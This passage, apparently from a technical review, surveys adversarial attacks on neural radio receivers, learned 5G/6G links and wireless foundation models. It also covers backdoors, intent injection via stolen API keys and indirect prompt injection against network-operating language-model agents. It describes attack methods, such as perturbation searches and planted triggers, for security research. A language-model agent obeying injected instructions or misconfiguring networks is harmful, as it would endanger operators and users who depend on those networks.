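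Elnashar's remedy is to run both receivers and use the conventional one when they disagree on more than 5 percent of the bits. This restored normal performance when there were three pilot symbols. But when the phone was moving fast, the conventional receiver failed while DeepRx worked, and the rule still chose the conventional one 60.5 percent of the time. An attacker who corrupted the pilots might exploit this by making the conventional receiver fail first. A second rule, which favours the receiver with higher confidence, handled the fast-moving phone but partly failed with three pilot symbols, because DeepRx had high confidence in wrong results in that case.

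Running both also adds delay, which Elnashar puts at under 5 percent. That matches the published totals for a CPU, but on a GPU the total rises from 32.6 to 46.0 milliseconds, or 41 percent. A 5G slot in this test lasts one millisecond.

### Tests on real radios

Faster neural receivers already run on hardware. In *Design of a Standard-Compliant Real-Time Neural Receiver for 5G NR* (2024), Wiesmayr, Cammerer and colleagues reduced the running time to below one millisecond while losing less than 0.7 dB in performance. NVIDIA tested a prototype with Rohde & Schwarz, a maker of test equipment, and measured block error rates close to the simulated ones. *Design and Over-the-Air Evaluation of a Digital Twin-Driven Site-Specific Neural Receiver* (2026) compares one conventional and two neural receivers at five positions in an indoor corridor, with the same radio settings for each. None of these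 tests included an attacker, but adding one to the corridor set-up would take only one more radio. *Sionna Research Kit* (2025) offers a platform for running a neural receiver inside a working 5G network.

Researchers have attacked other physical-layer models over the air, mostly on Wi-Fi equipment. *Exploring Practical Vulnerabilities of Machine Learning-based Wireless Systems* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) targeted FIRE, a model that predicts the downlink channel from the uplink so that phones do not have to report it. The attacker used one antenna in a 10-by-7-metre laboratory, was not synchronised with the other radios, and prepared a universal perturbation that tolerated random timing and phase. The attack reduced the achievable data rate by 26.9 percent, compared with 13.1 percent for Gaussian noise.

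That comparison may favour the attack, because Liu and colleagues gave the attack and the Gaussian noise the same peak amplitude limit but not the same power. The limit was 20 percent of the legitimate signal's average amplitude. A disturbance at that limit on every subcarrier would have 4 percent of the legitimate signal's power, and the attack averaged 4.7 percent. Gaussian noise under the same limit would normally have less power.

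In *Magmaw*, Chang, Sun and colleagues (2023) attacked links in which neural networks convert images, video, speech or text directly into radio symbols. Their attacker did not know the model, the type of data or the modulation, and trained a generator on several surrogate models at once. With a PSR between −20 and −10 dB at the receiver, the attack lowered image quality by up to 8.04 dB. Even when the images were encrypted, the loss reached 5.88 dB.

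The phrase "over the air" can also describe tests in which the computed disturbance was never transmitted. Gajjar and colleagues used software radios for the base station, phone and jammer in their O-RAN experiment, but the malicious xApp changed the stored spectrogram. The table separates tests that transmitted the disturbance from those that applied it in software.

| Target | Radio link | Did the computed disturbance cross the air? | Main result |
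|---|---|---|---|
| Two neural receivers | Simulated 5G | No | Half of blocks fail at −10 dB on the larger receiver |
| Interference-detecting xApp | LTE/5G software radios | No, only the jamming did | Detector misses the jammer |
| Downlink channel predictor | Wi-Fi radios | Yes | Data rate down 26.9 percent |
| Learned image links | Wi-Fi-style software radios | Yes | Image quality down by up to 8.04 dB |

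The Wi-Fi results may not carry over to the networks that FIRE was designed for. Liu and colleagues' attacker learns its own channel by listening to the base station. This works on Wi-Fi but not in FIRE's intended networks, where uplink and downlink use different frequencies. When Liu and colleagues removed the attacker's channel knowledge, the attack's effect on the predicted channel's signal-to-noise ratio fell by 59.5 percent. The average loss would then be about 1.6 dB instead of 4.1 dB, less than the 2.1 dB that Gaussian noise caused.

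## What carries over to 6G designs

3GPP has not yet written a binding 6G specification. According to *6G Needs Agents* (Ferrag, Lakas and Debbah, 2026), Release 20 contains the first 6G studies, and Release 21 will begin the specifications. The International Telecommunication Union, which sets global requirements for each mobile generation, is aiming for technology proposals in early 2029 and a full system definition in 2030. Published attacks on "6G" models therefore target research designs, some of which may never enter the standard.

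Many of these designs have an "AI-native" air interface, meaning that the radio protocol itself supports learned functions. In 5G, a phone can use a neural receiver without the base station knowing. Lin (2026), in *Toward AI-Native 6G Air Interface*, points out that this changes once the base station adapts its signal to suit the neural receiver, because both ends then depend on the neural network working. He describes five levels of dependence:

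1. **Ordinary pilots.** The neural receiver is a private improvement inside the phone.
2. **Fewer pilots.** The pilots still have their own places in the signal, but the receiver has to fill in more of the channel by itself.
3. **Irregular pilots.** Their placement adapts to the phone's speed and surroundings.
4. **Superimposed pilots.** Pilots and data share the same times and frequencies, so the two ends have to agree on how to combine them.
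5. **No pilots.** The receiver infers the channel from the structure of the data.

Lin considers the second level attractive for early 6G and the fifth a longer-term research direction.

Fewer pilots could help an attacker. If the base station sends half as many, an attacker who disturbs only the pilots can put twice as much power on each one, a gain of 3 dB. But a neural receiver also gets channel information from the data symbols, which may make it less dependent on pilots, so the net effect would have to be tested. In Lin's example of superimposed pilots, the system learned to concentrate pilot energy in a few places when the phone moved slowly and to spread it out when the phone moved fast. Lin did not simulate an attack, but this concentration might make a slow phone easier to target, especially if the pattern is published in the standard.

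He proposes that every learned mode should have a conventional one to fall back on. In a mode with fewer pilots, for example, the phone would regularly report its confidence that it can decode the next blocks, and one low-confidence report would bring back the normal pilots. Returning to fewer pilots would take several high-confidence reports in a row. If it took 20, an attacker who spoiled one report in every 20 could keep the link in its conventional mode indefinitely. The network would then save no airtime, but the phone would stay connected.

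An attack that makes decoding fail while the phone's confidence stays high would do more harm. Elnashar found such a failure even without an attacker: DeepRx got every block wrong, but its log-odds looked normal. As a second safeguard, the base station in Lin's procedure also monitors whether blocks arrive intact. That check does not depend on the model's confidence, but it detects a failure only after some data has been lost.

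Whether a 5G result applies to a 6G design depends on whether the model takes the same kind of input, whether the attacker has the same access, and whether the network can return to a conventional method.

| 6G design | Same kind of input? | Same access for the attacker? | Conventional fallback? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transmitter and receiver learned together | Yes, received radio samples | Yes, by radio | Only if both ends switch |
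| Semantic communication | Yes, received radio samples | Yes, by radio | Only if the sender can also send exact bits |
| Wireless foundation model | Yes, but one model serves many tasks | Yes, and the attacker may also have a copy of the shared model | Yes for most tasks, but many may need it at once |
| Language models and agents | No, mostly text and structured requests | No, an account or a document the model reads | Yes, if the old configuration remains available |

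### Transmitters and receivers learned together

Usama et al. and Bahramali et al. attacked autoencoder links, in which the transmitter and receiver are trained together. Two studies from 2026 extend that work.

In November, Ho, Lang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary-based Transfer Learning for Physical Attack on End-to-End Autoencoder Communications*, replaced the usual gradient attack with a genetic algorithm. It looks for one universal disturbance:

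1. Start with 100 candidate disturbances, most of them random and some computed from the gradient.
2. Simulate how many messages the receiver gets wrong under each candidate.
3. Combine and randomly alter the better candidates, then scale the results to the power limit.
4. Repeat for up to 250 rounds and keep the best.

The simulated links carry three, four or six bits per message. With four bits and a PSR of −2 dB, the receiver got about 20 percent of messages wrong under attack, compared with 0.9 percent under Gaussian noise of the same power. With three bits and −6 dB, the error rates were about 0.1 percent and 0.001 percent. The attack is therefore much more harmful than a jammer of the same power, but it is not faint, since a disturbance at −2 dB has 63 percent of the signal's power. As with Bahramali and colleagues' autoencoder, the attack may need this much power partly because the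 receiver takes in few numbers per message, only 14 real numbers on the four-bit link.

The study also shows how an attack can look stronger than it is. During the search, the best disturbance appeared to cause errors in 68 percent of messages, but it caused errors in only 24 percent when Ho and colleagues tested it with new noise. The search had tried each of the 16 possible messages with only one sample of noise, so it favoured disturbances that happened to work well with those samples. Averaging over ten samples lowered the apparent rate to 39 percent but did not produce a better disturbance. Anyone who reports an attack found this way should retest it on noise that the search did not use.

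Ho and colleagues then assumed that the attacker knows the message size and the number of symbols but not the neural networks. The attacker trains several autoencoders as surrogates, finds a disturbance for each, and transmits the direction that the disturbances have most in common. At a high signal-to-noise ratio, the error rate rose from 0.05 percent with four surrogates to 1.4 percent with ten, and did not rise further with 14. With an older black-box method, it rose from 0.04 percent with four surrogates to 0.77 percent with ten, so the number of surrogates mattered more than the new search method. At lower signal-to-noise ratios, the two methods were nearly equal.

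A disturbance computed on one autoencoder also worked on four other designs. At −6 dB, it raised the error rate from about 2.5 percent with no attack to between 7.4 and 8.7 percent. These figures don't compare the attack with noise of equal power. The attack still worked in simulations with fading, timing errors and frequency errors, although it weakened when the attacker's signal travelled further. Ho and colleagues did not test it on real radios.

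*Intelligent Disruption*, from July, simulates four attackers, each using 16 antennas to target one of four receivers. Some of each attacker's signal leaks to the other three receivers, where the combined leakage could reveal the attack. To limit this risk, one neural network sets the attackers' transmit powers based on the receivers' positions. A second network, a generator, takes the attacker's channel as input and learns to produce disturbances that make the attacked signal resemble a clean one. Of the six methods compared in simulation, this one had the highest success rate and changed the received waveform the least.

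These results do not show how much the attack adds to ordinary jamming, because none of the other five methods was plain noise. The success rate also includes messages that the receiver would have got wrong without the attack. A small change to the waveform does not prove that the attack is hard to detect, because a real receiver never has the clean version of the signal and so cannot measure the change. It would look for other signs, such as more power than expected. The attackers are also synchronised with the transmitter and receivers and have estimates of their channels, which the study describes as a worst case.

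The 5G evidence on radio attacks applies quite directly to this design, because the receiver's input and the attacker's access are the same. The attacker still has to deal with the channel, the timing and the noise baseline. A phone with a neural receiver for standard signals can fall back to a conventional method on its own, but in this design both ends have to switch, because a conventional receiver cannot decode symbols learned by a neural network. The message that triggers the switch should not depend on the learned link.

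The error rates will not carry over. A message of three to six bits is much shorter than the 1,392-bit blocks in Saini and colleagues' tests, and a practical 6G link would probably place an error-correcting code around the neural networks. The code could correct scattered errors, but it could also hide the gradient and make a fragile link look robust, as the LDPC decoder did in those tests.

### Semantic communication

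Semantic communication sends learned features that preserve the meaning of a message instead of its exact bits. For example, a receiver might rebuild a picture that shows the right scene even though few pixels match the original. 3GPP's first 6G technical report includes two uses of the idea.

In the March 2026 comparison by Zhang and colleagues, attackers needed up to 14 to 16 times as much power to disrupt the learned link as the conventional one. This contradicts many researchers' expectation that learned systems would be more fragile because they depend on deep learning. In one task, the attacker had to degrade small colour images to a fixed, poor quality. In the other, the attacker had to raise the reconstruction error for channel measurements from a 32-antenna base station to −16 dB.

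| Task | Signal-to-noise ratio | Attack power, conventional link | Attack power, learned link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 12 dB | 0.0075 | 0.11 |
| Channel measurements | 10 dB | 0.031 | 0.5 |

The absolute strength of these attacks is unclear because the published power values may not follow the stated definition. Zhang and colleagues define attack power as a total over all the symbols in a transmission, and an image takes 768 symbols with an average power of 1. On that definition, the learned image link fails at a PSR of about −38 dB, which is very fragile. If the published values are averages per symbol, it fails at about −10 dB. The ratio between the two systems is the same either way, but an engineer needs the absolute figure to judge whether an attack is practical.

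A simple linear model shows how far training on noisy signals, their explanation for the result, can protect the learned link. Suppose the decoder multiplies a disturbance in direction i by a gain g_i. Random noise with power σ² in every direction then causes an error of

σ² (g₁² + g₂² + … + g_N²).

Training on noise reduces this sum, which limits how large any single gain can be. An attacker, however, puts all its power P into the direction with the largest gain and causes an error of P · max g_i². If one direction accounts for most of the sum, the attacker is up to N times as effective as noise of the same total power, or 29 dB for 768 values. Training on noise therefore limits the damage but does not remove the attacker's usual advantage over noise.

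The finding also depends on the conventional link used for comparison. In the image test, the factor of 14 is for an LDPC code in which only one bit in six is redundant. A conventional link also loses the compressed image abruptly once its decoder cannot correct the errors, while the learned link's picture gets worse gradually. This favours the learned link when the measure is picture quality. But in a real 5G network, a checksum would detect the lost block and the sender would transmit it again. A semantic receiver may output a plausible but wrong picture with no sign of failure, which could be more dangerous than a missing picture for a remotely controlled machine.

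The factor of 14 also depends on the strength of the attacks. Zhang and colleagues attacked the conventional link in two ways. One attack learned by trial and error where to add noise. The other targeted the LDPC code's exposed bits and needed about a third as much power. With only the trial-and-error attack, the factor would have been 5.

The mathematical proof gives conditions under which the learned link is at least as robust as the conventional one. Some of these conditions cover cases where the conventional link cannot reach the target quality even without an attack, so they provide little information about the effect of attacks.

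This is consistent with the successful attacks on semantic systems. Chang and colleagues damaged learned image links over the air, and Slim and colleagues found that small changes inside a transmitter could ruin the sentences it sent, but neither result shows that a conventional link would have done better under the same attack. It is reasonable to conclude that a semantic link can be attacked by radio like any other learned receiver, but not to assume that it is weaker than the link it replaces. Zhang and colleagues' attacker knew the whole system, saw the received signal before choosing a disturbance, and added the disturbance without sending it through a channel of its own, so the comparison still needs repeating on real radios.

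### One backbone for many tasks

In most 5G research, engineers train a separate neural network for each task. A wireless foundation model instead learns general features from a large amount of radio data, and engineers then adapt it to particular tasks. *A Comprehensive Survey of Wireless Foundation Models for AI-Native 6G Networks* (Khan, Al Sbeihi and colleagues, 2026) lists WirelessGPT, the Large Wireless Model and WavesFM among recent examples. The training data it describes range from channel measurements and raw samples to observations of network behaviour.

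Pacheco Huachaca, Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Wireless Foundation Models*, set out the structure in two steps:

z = f(x), then y_t = h_t(z).

The shared backbone f turns the radio input x into a list of features z. A small network h_t, called a head, turns those features into the output for task t, such as a beam or a location. Training the heads takes far less labelled data than training a full model for every task.

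A disturbance δ that changes the features affects every head that uses them. An attacker with a copy of the backbone could look for the δ that maximises

‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖.

An attack on the shared backbone's features requires no labels or knowledge of the heads, but it is not guaranteed to make any particular task fail. Suppose the backbone outputs two features and the attack changes the first by 3 and the second by 0. A head that relies on the first feature will make a large error, while the output of a head that uses only the second will not change. Tasks that rely on the same features are the most likely to fail together.

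Gopalakrishnan and Hailes found that attacks on Wi-Fi sensing transfer poorly between separate models. When the disturbance was 40 dB weaker than the signal, attacks computed on one model almost never fooled another. At 5 dB weaker, they succeeded 14.5 percent of the time on one activity-recognition dataset and 22.1 percent on another. Attempts to make a model identify a person as someone else almost never transferred at any power. Separately trained models therefore give a network some accidental protection, because a disturbance that fools one often fails against the others. A shared backbone removes part of that protection, since all the tasks use the same parameters.

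Poisoning could spread in a similar way if a supplier planted a backdoor in the backbone before anyone had decided which tasks the backbone would serve. *Backdooring Acoustic Foundation Models for Physically Realizable Triggers* (2026) studies this threat for models that process sound. The attacker does not know the later tasks or their labels, so it cannot choose one wrong answer to aim for. It instead tries to make the features useless whenever the trigger is present. The same reasoning applies to a radio model whose future tasks are unknown, but the paper's results may not carry over, because sound recordings and radio signals pass through different hardware and channels.

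The measured result closest to this topic comes from a case study in *Trustworthy GenAI over 6G* (Bui, Trinh and Kim, 2025). The study used gradient attacks on Port-LLM, a large language model adapted to choose the best position for a fluid antenna, which can move its active point among several places called ports. The attacks altered the channel measurements that the model takes as input. The model's accuracy settled at around 95 percent without an attack, but under attack it fell further in each successive period as the attacker refined the disturbance.

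The case study shows that a large language model adapted to a radio task can still be vulnerable to small input changes. Port-LLM performs only one task, so the study does not show that a weakness spreads from one task to another. The attacker also adjusts its disturbance using the model's loss, which an outsider would not have because calculating it requires the correct answer.

Bui and colleagues also tested a defence that keeps generating new attacks and adjusting the model to withstand them. The defended model learned more slowly but then stayed stable. They define a system as secure if its performance stays above a minimum under any attack, but an experiment with one family of gradient attacks cannot show that a system meets this standard. The rest of their threat model, in which false signals corrupt a simulated copy of the network and then mislead a language model, is conjecture.

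How widely a weakness would spread also depends on how much the tasks share. Pacheco Huachaca and colleagues find growing evidence that wireless foundation models learn reusable features, but the evidence varies considerably between tasks and often comes from test data that resemble the training data. If engineers have to retrain much of the backbone for each task, the models may no longer have the same weaknesses. Researchers could test this by computing one disturbance on a public backbone and measuring its effect on versions adapted to five or six tasks. They could compare the results with the effect of equal-power noise and with the disturbance's effect on separately trained models.

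Most of these tasks can fall back on conventional methods, which already exist for choosing beams and measuring channels. But an operator who distrusts the backbone would have to switch all of its tasks at once. The network would then need enough spare capacity to handle more pilots, longer beam sweeps and more processing simultaneously. A shared backbone does help the defender in one way, because repairing it could protect every task, although each adapted version would need retesting.

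### Control by language models and agents

In some 6G designs, an operator states a goal, called an intent, and software turns it into network settings. An intent might be to give a hospital's video calls priority over other traffic. Ferrag and colleagues propose that language-model agents interpret such goals and plan the steps, while conventional software checks and carries out each action. 3GPP's report on 6G uses also describes AI agents that interpret intents and make decisions together. None of this is in a binding specification.

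An attacker who can submit an intent does not need to disturb any signal. *Intent injection attacks are a new worry for AI-native 6G networks* (Markovic, 2026) describes a September study by researchers at the University of Ottawa and Nokia Bell Labs. In the study, the attacker uses a stolen API key, a credential that lets software send requests to the network, to submit harmful intents hidden among routine ones. One example changes a rule that blocks and logs certain traffic so that it discards the traffic and keeps only limited logs.

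The researchers built their own dataset of 1,100 intents, partly with a language model's help. It includes 20 basic attacks and nine variants of each. They tested whether software could detect the harmful requests, but did not apply those requests to a network or measure the damage.

A list of 88 suspicious terms caught only about 10 percent of the malicious intents, so simple word filters are a weak defence. The researchers also looked at the order and timing of requests. They simulated attackers who send harmful intents at a steady average pace, at random, or at a pace that rises or falls over time. They then tested two detectors on runs of up to six requests. One, trained on labelled examples, caught between about 75 and 96 percent of runs with a malicious intent, depending on the pattern. The other, trained only on normal activity, did best of all in three of the four patterns but missed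 about a third of such runs in the steady one. An older detector that checks requests one at a time caught roughly 50 to 60 percent of malicious cases.

These figures probably exaggerate the benefit of looking at runs. To imitate ambiguous cases, the researchers relabelled 40 malicious intents as harmless and 90 harmless ones as malicious. If the 20 basic attacks and their variants make up 200 malicious intents, 250 intents carry the malicious label after relabelling, and 90 of those have harmless content. A detector that judged every intent correctly by its content would catch only 160 of the 250, or 64 percent. The older detector's result is close to that maximum.

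A run is also easier to catch than a single request. If a detector catches 60 percent of malicious requests and its misses are independent, it will flag at least one request in 94 percent of runs that contain three. The false alarm rate also matters, because a detector that flagged every run would catch every attack. The researchers chose the four timing patterns themselves, but an attacker who knew about the detectors could copy the timing of the account whose key they had stolen.

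An agent can also take harmful instructions from something it reads, such as a fault report or a log entry, which is called indirect prompt injection. *NetInjectBench* (2026) tests agents that operate networks. It contains ordinary tasks, obvious attacks, more realistic attacks that imitate urgent or incomplete information, and major changes that somebody has really approved. Without the last group, a defence that blocked every major change would look perfectly safe, even though it would be useless to an operator.

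In these tests, a program separate from the language model checks for approval. Text such as "the manager has approved this" therefore has no effect unless the approval system has a matching record. The check works only if nobody has tampered with those records.

Most of the defences that researchers have tested on 5G radio models do not apply here:

- **Adversarial training within a power limit.** Changing one word can reverse the meaning of a request, so there is no equivalent of a disturbance that is too weak to matter.
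- **Randomised smoothing.** Its guarantee covers small numerical changes, not a differently worded instruction.
- **Input cleaning.** An autoencoder can learn what a normal signal looks like, but a harmful request may be perfectly normal in form.
- **Authentication on its own.** A stolen key is valid, and a genuine log can contain text that an attacker caused someone to write.

The protections that carry over come from the network controller. Malicious xApps and malicious intents both come from sources the system accepts, so limiting what each account can change reduces the harm from either. The controller can also refuse certain actions, such as switching off every cell in an area, regardless of the model's output. Unlike beam decisions, changes to network policy can often wait for a person to approve them, and the old configuration can stay in place until then.

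Radio attacks could still reach an agent indirectly. If a disturbance corrupts a measurement that the agent uses to configure a cell, the agent may make a bad decision even if it receives no harmful text. This resembles the false position reports in Apruzzese and colleagues' tests. It is an open question whether a language model would notice the inconsistency more often than a conventional controller would.

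### Security requirements in the standards

3GPP's existing rules for AI models mainly cover their management. According to Lin, specification TS 28.105 covers training, testing, deployment, monitoring, updating and withdrawal. These controls, like Release 19's signalling for switching off learned functions, help once somebody has found a weakness, but finding it requires a test that includes an attacker.

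O-RAN's rules on signed applications and access roles protect against tampering but not against disturbed measurements. Ferrag and colleagues note that ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, is developing frameworks for automated network management. As language models gain more control in 6G networks, these frameworks will have to cover who may approve an action as well as who may submit a request.

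Lin's proposal for 6G includes a test that could be extended to attacks. Every vendor's device would be tested on the same range of simulated channels, speeds and noise levels, and a device that reported high confidence would have to decode the promised share of blocks. In conditions outside its normal range, the device would have to report low confidence within a time limit, and it could wrongly report high confidence only rarely. Testers could add deliberate disturbances at several stated powers to those unusual conditions, along with random noise of the same power.

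The test needs an adaptive attack, because vendors could train their models to withstand exactly the disturbances in a fixed set. This conflicts with another of Lin's aims, which is to let vendors keep their models secret and test them only from the outside. A test laboratory could resolve the conflict by examining the model under a confidentiality agreement, or by supervising the vendor as it runs an agreed attack procedure. Release 21 is the first chance to make such a test binding for 6G equipment.
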